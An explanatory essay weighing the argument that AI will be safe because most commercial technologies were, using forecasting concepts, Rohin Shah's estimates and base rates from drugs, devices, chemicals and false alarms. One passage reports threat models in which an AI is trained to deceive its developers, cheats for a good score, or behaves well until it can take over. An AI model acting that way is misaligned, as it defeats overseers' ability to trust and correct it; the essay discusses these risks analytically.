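# Do technologies built for profit usually turn out safe? Historical base rates and their limits for AI

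## The argument from past technologies and the terms it uses

The argument from past technologies holds that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably turn out safe, because most technologies built for profit have. It is part of a wider debate about whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Some AI researchers think this is likely enough to deserve urgent work. Others point out that a great many new technologies have appeared since the Industrial Revolution, and that people predicted disaster from a good number of them, but most of those disasters never came. A few technologies, such as leaded petrol, did go badly wrong. Supporters of the argument treat these as exceptions, and add that a company whose product hurts people risks losing customers and lawsuits, so it has reasons to find and fix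 the fault.

How much people can learn about AI from past technologies depends on how well they can reason from past cases to a new one. Most of the terms for this kind of reasoning come from psychologists who study forecasting.

### Forecasting from similar cases

Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) takes an example from *Superforecasting*, a book by the political scientist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, about estimating whether an American family, the Renzettis, keeps a pet. The book's best forecasters would first look up the share of American households that own a pet, which is about 62 per cent. Only then would they adjust that figure up or down for what they know about the Renzettis, such as where they live and how many children they have.

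The 62 per cent is a base rate, which is the share of past cases in a class that had a given outcome. The class, here American households, is the reference class. Taking the outside view means forecasting a case from how similar past cases turned out, before looking at its details. Taking the inside view means forecasting it from those details and a causal story about them.

The adjustment is easy to follow in odds. A base rate of 62 per cent means odds of 62 to 38, or about 1.6 to 1. If the Renzettis have a fenced garden, and fenced gardens are twice as common among households with pets as among households without, the odds double to about 3.3 to 1 and the probability rises to 77 per cent. The result also depends on the base rate. If only 10 per cent of households owned pets, the same garden would raise the probability to just 18 per cent.

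The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, according to LessWrong's *Inside Outside View*. In an early and much-quoted use of the terms, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers treat the problem in front of them as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Their best-known illustration, reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, concerns a team that Kahneman joined in 1976 to write a curriculum on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked the members to write down how long the rest of the work would take, and their guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40 per cent had given up, and that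 he could think of no other team that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also judged Kahneman's team to be slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

The anecdote is weak evidence because it is a single case and the expert was working from memory. Kahneman and Lovallo still concluded firmly that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate when both are applied with equal skill. Zach Freitas-Groff quotes this conclusion in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to defend using reference classes for AI. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association encouraged its members in 2005 to use reference class forecasting alongside their traditional methods, especially for unusual projects.

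Tetlock drew similar advice from forecasting tournaments. His Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions set by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, and named the top 2 per cent each year "superforecasters". Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* that superforecasters treat uniqueness as a matter of degree and look for comparison classes even when an event seems to have no precedent, such as the hunt for a particular terrorist leader. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the project's randomised trial of a one-hour training module. The module taught the outside view along with probabilistic reasoning and ways of avoiding biases, so the trial could not isolate what the outside view contributed.

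Kahneman's expert could recall other teams doing nearly the same job, and tournament forecasters soon found out whether they had been right. Nobody forecasting the effects of advanced AI has either advantage. Tetlock and Gardner themselves advise against trying to forecast some things, such as who will win a presidential election twelve years away. A base rate for AI can still be a starting point, but it carries less authority than one like the share of households that own a pet.

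### The argument in four premises

Put in these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI is an economic technology: a technology developed mainly because people would pay to use it.
2. Few economic technologies have done great harm.
3. Weapons do not belong in the comparison.
4. Commercial incentives explain the good record, and they also act on AI developers.

Conclusion: AI will probably be safe.

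Premise 1 places AI in a reference class, and premise 2 gives the base rate for that class. Premise 3 protects the base rate by excluding weapon-like technologies, which are those whose purpose, or main value to their buyers, is the power to harm or threaten others. A list that included nerve gas and hydrogen bombs would have a much worse safety record than a list of things people buy for the home and the office.

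Unlike the other premises, premise 4 is a causal claim, so it brings in some of the inside view. Someone who knows why past technologies were mostly safe can check whether the same cause acts on AI companies, rather than having to hope that AI resembles those technologies in whatever way mattered. A critic can also accept the whole historical record and still reject the conclusion, by showing that the incentives on AI developers are weaker or favor something other than safety.

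Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only a probability, and how reassuring it is depends on the stakes. If one economic technology in fifty had done great harm, the starting estimate for AI would be 2 per cent, which would be a minor risk to an investor but an alarming chance of human extinction.

### Who argues this way

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a sweeping version of this argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the fear that our own inventions will destroy us is as old as the myth of Prometheus, and that fire can burn down cities but also became a foundation of civilisation. In his view, the benefits of most new technologies, and perhaps all of them, far exceed the harms. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a related case the same year in a public debate in Toronto. He said that Socrates distrusted writing, the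 Catholic Church feared the printing press, and people once thought that passengers could not breathe on a train travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. His opponent Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

Andreessen mostly discusses the balance of good and harm from technologies. LeCun's examples belong to a different reference class, past warnings, so the base rate he needs is the share that came true. Econlib's writer applies the same reasoning to disasters in general, saying that they do happen but that almost every prediction of a specific one fails. That may well be right, but a collection of foolish predictions can't establish it, because it leaves out the warnings that proved correct. People who called hydrogen airships dangerous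 were right, as were the doctors who objected to lead in petrol. To get a rate, someone would have to list the warnings about many technologies before knowing how each had turned out.

In a conversation summarised in Rohin Shah's newsletter, the economist Robin Hanson argued that most fields advance in small, continuous steps and that AI should do the same, which suggested to him that human-level systems were centuries off. He expected intelligence to consist of many tools that each have to be discovered separately. He also responded to people who see AI as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what can go wrong when one party acts on behalf of another. He said that in the existing research, the losses from such problems stay limited even when the agent is smarter than the principal. Shah agreed with nearly everything else but found this implausible for perfectly rational agents.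 He reported that he and others had searched for papers on the point and found few.

Hanson's base rate measures the speed of progress and doesn't directly measure harm. It is relevant to safety because slow progress leaves time to see what is going wrong. He concluded that perhaps a hundred people should monitor the problem while most effort waited for concrete designs. He was speaking before chatbots reached a mass market, and his comparison of the AI boom with earlier ones that achieved little has aged badly. His expectation of continuous progress has held up better, and Shah still shares it.

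Shah's version has attracted the most attention, partly because he gave a probability. In August 2019, when he was a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, he spoke to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* gives an "extremely rough" 90 per cent chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by working against humans, even if the people now worried about the long-term future do nothing more about it. His main reason was that AI would develop gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail fatally, and researchers would fix the underlying fault instead of patching over it. He gave the example of fairness, where a large body of research followed once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. He gave less weight to his expectation that more capable systems would be easier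 to interpret, and to his doubt that future AI would fit the standard picture of a machine with one fixed objective and a separate store of knowledge about the world.

The estimate depends almost entirely on AI developing gradually. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah put the chance of doom at around 70 per cent, though he stressed that he hardly knew what such a world would look like. Since his overall estimate of the risk was 10 per cent, this implies that he gave such a jump at most about a one-in-seven chance. A larger chance would by itself have pushed the total above 10 per cent.

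People have often quoted the 90 per cent as the chance that AI will be "safe", which is how Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, introduced it online. Readers objected that the word covers far more than Shah had claimed. Shah agreed that the figure concerned only AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. It leaves out, for instance, harm done by people using AI. He also asked readers not to take the number too seriously, since at another time of day he might have said 80 or 95 per cent.

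This argument differs considerably from Andreessen's appeal to the record of technology, but the two overlap. Shah wrote in his newsletter that most of his optimism came from outside-view considerations, chiefly that warning signs would appear and that researchers would heed them. In a reply to Bergal's readers, he argued more openly from history, writing that life has broadly improved over time, so the default prediction is that it will keep improving, and that the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution did not exceed people's ability to adapt. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he listed "planes don't crash" among the observations that made him a little more optimistic. He had also told AI Impacts that historical case studies could change his mind about how AI researchers would handle problems by default, so by his own account the record of other industries is relevant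 evidence.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reject the plan of correcting AI as it develops. They argue that nobody knows how fast it will advance or how it will fail, and that waiting for faults to appear is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. This is a good reason to prepare, and Shah, who works on preparing for these risks, is unlikely to dispute it, but it is weaker evidence that his estimate is too high. A reader of his newsletter raised an objection that bears more directly on the estimate, describing a habit in machine learning of applying one fix after another until something seems to work. If researchers respond to warning signs that way, gradual development will help much less than Shah supposed.

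Shah now leads the work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most tasks. 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers that address large global problems, released a new interview with him on 2 June 2026, according to Play Podcasts. The host, Robert Wiblin, recorded it on 4 December 2025. He summarized Shah's view of catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems acquire goals disastrously at odds with human ones, as "plausible but unlikely".

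In the transcript *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says he knows of no compelling argument that such a catastrophe happens by default, although several arguments make it plausible enough to justify a great deal of work. One is that developers will accidentally train AI to deceive them, which Shah thinks could easily happen. But developers train systems on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so he thinks the natural prediction is a system that cheats to get a good score at the end of the week. A plan to take over the world, he says, would need much longer-term goals. He expects many problems to appear early, but concedes that AI will at some point become powerful enough to take over, that a system might behave well until then, and that safety methods will have to keep working past that point without first being tested there. The good behaviour of today's models doesn't reassure him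 much, because his original worry was about systems too capable for people to oversee.

Shah now puts more stress on the weakness of the arguments for catastrophe than in 2019. Weak arguments change a forecaster's starting estimate only slightly, so this position also relies on that estimate being low, and the record of past technologies is one of the few places to look for a low starting estimate.

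### Four standards of harm

Premise 2 is that few economic technologies have done great harm. People who agree with it may mean quite different things by it, but four standards cover most of them.

- Under the serious-harm standard, a technology counts as harmful if it caused any serious injury or damage.
- Under the withdrawal standard, it counts as harmful if a government banned it or its makers took it off the market for safety reasons.
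- Under the net-harm standard, it counts as harmful if its total costs to society exceeded its total benefits.
- Under the catastrophe standard, it counts as harmful only if it caused irreversible damage on a global scale.

The table applies them to five familiar cases. The drug is rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. CFCs are the refrigerant and aerosol gases that thinned the ozone layer.

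| Technology | Serious-harm standard | Withdrawal standard | Net-harm standard | Catastrophe standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful |
| Coal power | Harmful | Harmful in some countries | Disputed | Disputed |
| Rofecoxib | Harmful | Harmful | Disputed | Not harmful |
| Leaded petrol | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Disputed |
| CFCs | Harmful | Harmful | Disputed | Not harmful, as the ozone layer is recovering |

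Some of these verdicts are judgement calls. Even the telephone fails the serious-harm standard, since drivers crash while using one. Coal gave countries cheap power but fouled the air and warmed the climate. Much of that harm is an externality, meaning it falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. Whether coal's benefits outweigh its harms depends on the period and on the price one puts on future warming. The verdict on CFCs depends on whether the alternative was no refrigeration or a different gas.

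These five cases are illustrations, not a sample. All five are harmful under the serious-harm standard, but none clearly is under the catastrophe standard. A supporter and a critic could therefore agree on every fact about these cases, yet the supporter could report a safety record of 100 per cent and the critic a record of zero.

For AI, the catastrophe standard is the closest to the main worry, but it is still looser than existential catastrophe, because the world can suffer permanent damage and keep most of its future prospects. Much of the evidence that companies correct their mistakes comes from lesser harms. The withdrawal of rofecoxib counts against premise 2 under the withdrawal standard, but it supports premise 4, since the manufacturer eventually took a dangerous product off the market. Inferring "AI will not cause a catastrophe" from "companies fix dangerous products" changes the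 standard, and so requires a reason to think that what works for the smaller harm also works for the larger one.

### Products, product families or whole technologies

The base rate also depends on what counts as a single item. Rofecoxib is a failure if the items are products. But it belongs to a family of painkillers, the COX-2 inhibitors, at least one of which doctors still prescribe, and if the item is modern medicine as a whole, few people would call it harmful on balance, so it is recorded as a success. Leaded petrol likewise may not appear as a separate failure if the item is the motor car.

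Freitas-Groff's estimates vary widely depending on what is counted. For the share of products with a serious defect, he collected figures on car recalls, drug withdrawals and the weight of recalled meat, along with the American standard for acceptable cancer risk. They range from about two in ten billion to 58.5 per cent. He also estimated the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction, using a statistical rule for events that have never happened. After *n* cases without an extinction, the rule gives a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1). A long list of single inventions therefore gives a lower probability than a short list of broad categories, even though both cover the same history without an extinction. His estimates of this probability range from 0.61 to 6.33 per cent.

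A person can count AI at any of these levels: each model that a company releases, large language models as a family, or AI as a whole. If the unit is the single model, even a very good record per model may offer little comfort, because there will be many models. Suppose each release had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. After a hundred releases, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. If the unit is AI as a whole, there is only one case to forecast, and the list of comparable technologies is much shorter.

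## How often commercial products and chemicals proved harmful

Nobody has listed every economic technology and recorded which ones did harm. The closest thing to a measured base rate comes from a few industries in which a government keeps a register of what companies may sell, and researchers have traced what happened to the entries. They nearly always count single products or substances. Most use something like the serious-harm standard or the withdrawal standard, and none weigh total costs against total benefits.

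### Drugs

Harm from drugs is the best documented, because companies need permission before they sell a drug and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects afterwards. The best-known rate comes from a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA* by Nicholas Downing and colleagues. *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, a post by katheride on a medical college's library site, reprints the abstract. The study followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010 until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted a "safety event" if a drug left the market for safety reasons, or if the FDA added a boxed warning (the most prominent warning on an American drug label) or issued a safety communication about it. Seventy-one drugs (32 per cent) had at least one safety event, but only three (1.4 per cent) left the market.

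A safety event means that somebody recognised a new risk, regardless of how many people the drug injured, so the 32 per cent isn't quite a rate of serious harm. Harms that the FDA already knew about at approval don't count, so a very toxic cancer drug with an accurate label can have no safety events.

Counts from other countries give similar results. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covers 185 drugs that the European regulator approved over the same decade. By April 2013, 53 of them (28.6 per cent) had prompted a safety letter to health professionals or been withdrawn in at least one of four countries: France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. Five (2.7 per cent) had been withdrawn in at least one of the four. According to *How safe are new drugs?*, 19 of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 through 2009 (3.6 per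 cent) later left the market for safety reasons, and two more left because their harms outweighed their benefits.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers the 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval in the United States between 2011 and 2020. This route lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, while further trials go on. By April 2025 the FDA had taken some safety action on 36 of the drugs, or 69.2 per cent, and two had left the market for safety reasons. Most of those actions only added to the ordinary "warnings and precautions" on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. The actions they did count (boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals) affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23 per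 cent. By that stricter standard, these cancer drugs did no worse than the earlier group, although some had been on sale for less than five years.

### Medical devices

For devices, the most relevant count is of those that already contain AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) covers the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent). The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that these 60 devices had 182 recall events, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, and that about 43 per cent of recalls came within a year of authorisation.

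The 182 is harder to interpret than the 60. One fault can produce several recall numbers, and one recall number can cover several devices, so the researchers counted recalls in more than one way. In the United States, device "recalls" also include repairs and software updates that leave the product in use, so a recall is a less drastic step than withdrawing a drug.

Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai, the study's lead author, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Makers bring most AI-enabled devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which usually requires no trial in patients. The share of the devices studied that have been recalled, 6.3 per cent, is likely to rise, since many had been on sale for only a year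 or two when the count ended.

### Pesticides and industrial chemicals

In the early 1990s the European Union began to review the roughly 1,000 active ingredients of pesticides already on sale in its member states. Manufacturers had to submit a dossier of test results for each substance they wanted to keep selling, and regulators then judged whether farmers could use it safely. The European Commission announced the outcome in March 2009. About 250 substances, or 26 per cent, had passed. About 70, or 7 per cent, had failed because the evaluation did not show that they were safe for people and the environment. The other 67 per cent left the market because nobody had submitted a dossier, the dossier was incomplete, or the company had withdrawn it.

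Of the roughly 320 substances that regulators judged in this review, about 22 per cent failed. The review doesn't show whether the 67 per cent of substances without an adequate dossier were safe. Companies may have dropped some because the tests would cost more than sales could repay, and others because they expected the substances to fail. The failure rate for the whole group was therefore between 7 per cent, if every substance without an adequate dossier was safe, and 74 per cent, if every one was unsafe. People sometimes cite the review as evidence that three quarters of old pesticides were dangerous, but that figure counts every substance without an adequate dossier as unsafe.

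Nobody has carried out a comparable review of all industrial chemicals on sale. Researchers have instead used computer models to estimate which chemicals might behave like persistent organic pollutants. These are toxic substances that resist breaking down, accumulate in living things and travel long distances. Examples are the insecticide DDT and PCBs, which manufacturers used as insulating fluids in electrical equipment. In *How Many Persistent Organic Pollutants Should We Expect?*, Martin Scheringer and colleagues (2012) screened 93,144 organic chemicals against the criteria of the Stockholm Convention, the treaty that restricts such pollutants. They found 510 candidates, or 0.5 per cent, with a range of 190 to 1,200 because the estimated properties were uncertain. Philip Howard and Derek Muir (2010) searched a list of 22,263 chemicals in North American commerce and identified 610, or 2.7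 per cent, as possibly persistent and prone to accumulate.

Howard and Muir's rate is higher partly because they looked for fewer properties and used expert judgement as well as software. Both results are predictions from chemical structure. A candidate may turn out to be harmless or made only in tiny amounts, and a chemical that isn't persistent can still do great damage.

### Why the rates differ so much

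The table brings the main counts together. The last row comes from Freitas-Groff's survey of product defects.

| What was counted | Period | Standard | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 new drugs, US | Approved 2001–2010, followed to 2017 | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32.0% |
| The same 222 drugs | Same | Withdrawal for safety | 1.4% |
| 185 new drugs, four EU countries | Approved 2001–2010, followed to 2013 | Safety letter or withdrawal | 28.6% |
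| 528 new drugs, Canada | Approved 1990–2009 | Withdrawal for safety | 3.6% |
| 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, US | Approved 2011–2020, followed to 2025 | Any safety action, including ordinary label warnings | 69.2% |
| 950 AI-enabled medical devices, US | Authorised by November 2024 | At least one recall | 6.3% |
| About 1,000 pesticide ingredients, EU | On sale before 1993, reviewed by 2009 | Failed the safety review | 7% |
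| The same 1,000 ingredients | Same | No adequate dossier | 67% |
| 93,144 organic chemicals | Screened in 2012 | Predicted to be a persistent pollutant | 0.5% |
| Car models, US | Within 50 years of production | Any safety recall | 58.5% |

Much of the variation in these rates comes from what counts as harm. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* examined American drugs for rare diseases between 1999 and 2018. Of these drugs, 69.2 per cent had a safety-related change to the label, 14.5 per cent had a boxed warning or a suspension, and none left the market permanently for safety reasons. One leukaemia drug, ponatinib, went off sale in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. It returned two months later because its benefits still outweighed the risk for a small group of patients.

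Freitas-Groff's range, from about 2 in ten billion to 58.5 per cent, mixes standards even more freely. The top figure is the share of car models that makers recalled for any defect within 50 years. Only 8.2 per cent had a defect that could kill. Freitas-Groff calculated the bottom figure by multiplying the share of American meat recalled in 2021, about 0.02 per cent by weight, by an assumed one-in-a-million chance that recalled meat kills someone. Without such assumed figures, his rates run from about 0.02 per cent to 58.5 per cent, which is still far too wide a range to give a forecaster one base rate.

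Testing before approval also matters. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, many because they prove unsafe or don't work. The low withdrawal rates therefore describe only drugs that passed this testing, and they are little guide to what companies would have sold without it. The Downing results only partly support this. Drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of safety events, and drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times the rate. But drugs that it reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events, which may simply be because they were easy cases.

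Recorded rates of harm also rise when people look harder. The four European regulators dealt with the same 185 drugs, but the French one issued safety communications about 50 and the Spanish one about 21. Among the cancer drugs, Mooghali and colleagues found safety actions for 92.3 per cent of those whose follow-up studies had to include safety analyses, against 61.5 per cent of the rest. The FDA may have required the analyses where it already expected problems, so closer attention may not explain the whole gap. The share of cars with reported defects also rose for decades, which Freitas-Groff attributed to growing concern with safety. An industry whose checks work can therefore have a higher recall rate than one where nobody is checking.

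Harm also takes time to appear. In the Downing study, the median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years. An older estimate, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, put the chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal at 20 per cent over 25 years, with half of the new boxed warnings coming within seven years. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* gives a rate of 3.4 per cent a year for monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs made from engineered immune proteins, with warnings accumulating over time on the market. Freitas-Groff concluded from his car and drug data that essentially all defects appear within ten years. The drug data can't support this, because half of the drugs had been followed for less than 11.7 years.

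Some harms are discovered only after a product is in mass use, partly because they are too rare to show up in trials. In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 40 million people against swine flu, and the vaccine turned out to be associated with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, in about one recipient in 100,000 to 200,000. Even at the higher of those rates, a trial with 5,000 volunteers would have had about a 95 per cent chance of producing no cases.

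Under the withdrawal standard, the counts for drugs support the optimistic side of premise 2, since between 1 and 4 per cent of approved drugs had to leave the market. Under a measure closer to the serious-harm standard, the figure is about a third, even though drugs undergo unusually strict testing before sale.

### The difference between untested and safe

All these counts include only the harms that somebody noticed. Nobody has studied most industrial chemicals closely enough for a lack of reported harm to be much evidence that they are safe.

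*Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution* (Wang et al., 2020) counted more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use in 19 countries and regions. Even the most heavily used have often had little testing. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency looked for public results from a basic set of toxicity tests on about 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found the full set of results for only 7 per cent of the chemicals and no results for 43 per cent. Testing has improved since then, particularly in Europe, where a law in force since 2007 requires companies to supply safety data before selling a chemical in large amounts.

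The American record on chemical bans shows how misleading withdrawal rates can be as a measure of safety. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already on sale stay on the market without new tests. Over the next forty years, the EPA used the act to restrict only five of these chemicals or groups of chemicals, and in 1991 a court overturned most of its ban on asbestos. This rate of less than one in ten thousand mostly reflects how hard the act made it to ban anything before Congress rewrote it in 2016.

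How much reassurance a clean record provides depends on how likely harm was to be detected. Suppose that 10 per cent of a group of chemicals are harmful. If testing catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones, a chemical with a clean record has about a 2 per cent chance of being harmful. If testing catches only 5 per cent of them, the chance is about 9.5 per cent, almost the same as before testing.

Proving that something is safe is harder still. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed just one substance in its category for those that are probably not carcinogenic to humans. The agency asks for strong evidence of no effect, and few people have a reason to pay for it. Most chemicals have never been shown to be safe, but this doesn't show that most of them are dangerous.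 The rate of harm among them is unknown, so supporters of the argument from past technologies can't count the untested majority as successes.

### When somebody has raised the alarm

Many experts have warned that AI is dangerous, so past warnings may be a closer reference class for it than commercial products in general. LeCun's examples come from this class. If most warnings turn out to be false alarms, the warnings about AI should worry us less.

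The best-known attempt to count false alarms is a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a European Environment Agency report. The chapter built on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, covered only warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Its editors had invited industry representatives to send examples of the opposite mistake but received no suitable ones.

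Hansen and Tickner therefore searched books, articles and websites for cases that somebody had called a false alarm or needless regulation, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from a few works that criticise health scares and environmental regulation. They checked each case against the scientific evidence, starting with reviews by international bodies, then those by national agencies, and reading journal articles where no official review existed.

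To count as a false alarm, a case had to involve a suspected risk that a regulator had acted on, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Later evidence also had to give at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain, PCBs, thinning of the ozone layer |
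| Unresolved | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted on the warning | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | The claim of safety left out other hazards | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
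| False alarm | 4 | Regulators acted, and the risk was not real | Saccharin, food irradiation |

Only two of the four false alarms, those over saccharin and food irradiation, were about whether a product was dangerous. The other two were the swine flu programme of 1976, when the feared epidemic never came, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971, when American officials wrongly expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before. The United States required a cancer warning on saccharin from 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, through a mechanism that most scientists now think doesn't operate in people. Irradiation kills bacteria and insects in food. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and approved no further uses for many years. Later reviews by the World Health Organization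 and others found irradiated food safe to eat.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution. Their evidence does not establish the first claim, because they measured how many alleged false alarms met a strict definition but never counted ignored warnings on the same basis.

The definition alone excludes many scares, because a baseless warning doesn't count as a false alarm if regulators sensibly did nothing about it. The clearest example is the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. It began with a 1998 paper about 12 children, which ten of its authors disowned in 2004 and the journal later retracted. A series of large studies found no link. Parents nevertheless refused the vaccine, and British vaccination rates fell. The case is missing from the count of four because health agencies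 kept recommending the vaccine throughout. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of regulation, which is what the chapter set out to be, but it removes some of the best evidence for scepticism about how often warnings come true.

But the 11 unregulated cases can't all be reclassified as false alarms either. They include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections and led to claims from hundreds of thousands of women.

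The criteria for a real risk drew the sharpest criticism. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to measure how often precaution goes wrong, but argued that the earlier version of the study called highly uncertain risks "real" without demonstrated harm. He wrote that the researchers had sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would help explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

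Some of the verdicts support him. Hansen and Tickner count monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, although the FDA classes it as generally recognised as safe. They keep nuclear power out of the false-alarm category partly because of concerns about its cost, which are irrelevant to whether people were right to fear accidents. But other verdicts are surprisingly lenient. They leave mad cow disease and its human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, among the unresolved cases, although the human form had already killed more than 170 people in Britain. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

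Later evidence has weakened the case for some of the alarms the chapter listed as unresolved and strengthened it for others. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. But in 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA, a chemical long used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer in humans.

If one accepts the 28 real risks, at least 32 per cent of the warnings were right. If all the unresolved and unregulated cases proved baseless, there would be 47 false alarms, or 53 per cent of the total. The share of baseless warnings in this collection is therefore between about 5 and 53 per cent, and Cox would put the upper limit higher.

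Even an exact figure would apply only to this collection, which is far from a random sample of warnings. Critics of regulation had chosen most of the cases because they thought the fears were unfounded, so false alarms should be more common here than among warnings in general. That makes it striking that so many of the warnings held up when checked. But the cases all concern health and the environment, and they were prominent enough for someone to write about. The collection omits warnings that were quickly forgotten and warnings so plainly right that nobody called them false.

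Hansen and Tickner also suggest that they found so few mistaken regulations because regulators usually have to show strong evidence before they act, affected companies may challenge them in court, and making rules is slow. Such a system will rarely regulate a harmless product, even if many warnings are baseless. The small number of mistaken regulations may therefore reflect the caution of regulators more than the accuracy of people who raise alarms.

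### Technology panics

Historians of innovation have collected evidence that points the other way. *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), by the Harvard technology policy scholar Calestous Juma, describes several centuries of resistance to new things. His cases include coffee, which officials in Mecca banned in 1511, and margarine, which the US Congress taxed in 1886 under pressure from dairy farmers. Several American states required sellers to dye margarine pink. In 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records because it feared that recorded music would put them out of work.

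Juma argued that much of this resistance came from people who stood to lose income, status or a way of life, and that they often expressed it as concern about safety. The dairy industry claimed that margarine was unhealthy. Thomas Edison, whose business depended on direct current, publicised the dangers of the alternating current that his rivals sold. If most warnings come from threatened competitors, they are poor evidence of danger. This explanation is harder to apply to AI, because many of the best-known warnings come from people who build it or used to.

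In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer described how adults had repeatedly become alarmed about the effects of new media on the young. In the 1950s they worried about comic books, and the US Senate held hearings on whether comics caused delinquency. In the 2000s they worried about sexual predators on social networking sites. The House of Representatives voted by a large majority in 2006 to restrict access to such sites in schools and libraries, but the bill never became law. A task force set up with state attorneys general later concluded that young people were much more likely to be bullied by their peers than targeted by sexual predators. Thierer thought that societies usually adapt to new media through education and experience, and that early restrictions would have deprived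 them of the benefits.

These histories conflict less with Hansen and Tickner's count than they seem to. Comic-book publishers censored themselves in response to the alarm, and the 2006 bill failed, so both cases would be unregulated alarms under the European definition. The two literatures also cover different kinds of harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether saccharin causes bladder cancer, but it's much harder to settle whether a medium has made teenagers unhappy or inattentive, and researchers still disagree about this for social media.

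Like LeCun's examples, though, the panics can't supply a base rate. Juma wanted to explain why people resist innovation, and Thierer wanted to warn against hasty regulation, so neither had reason to draw a representative sample of warnings.

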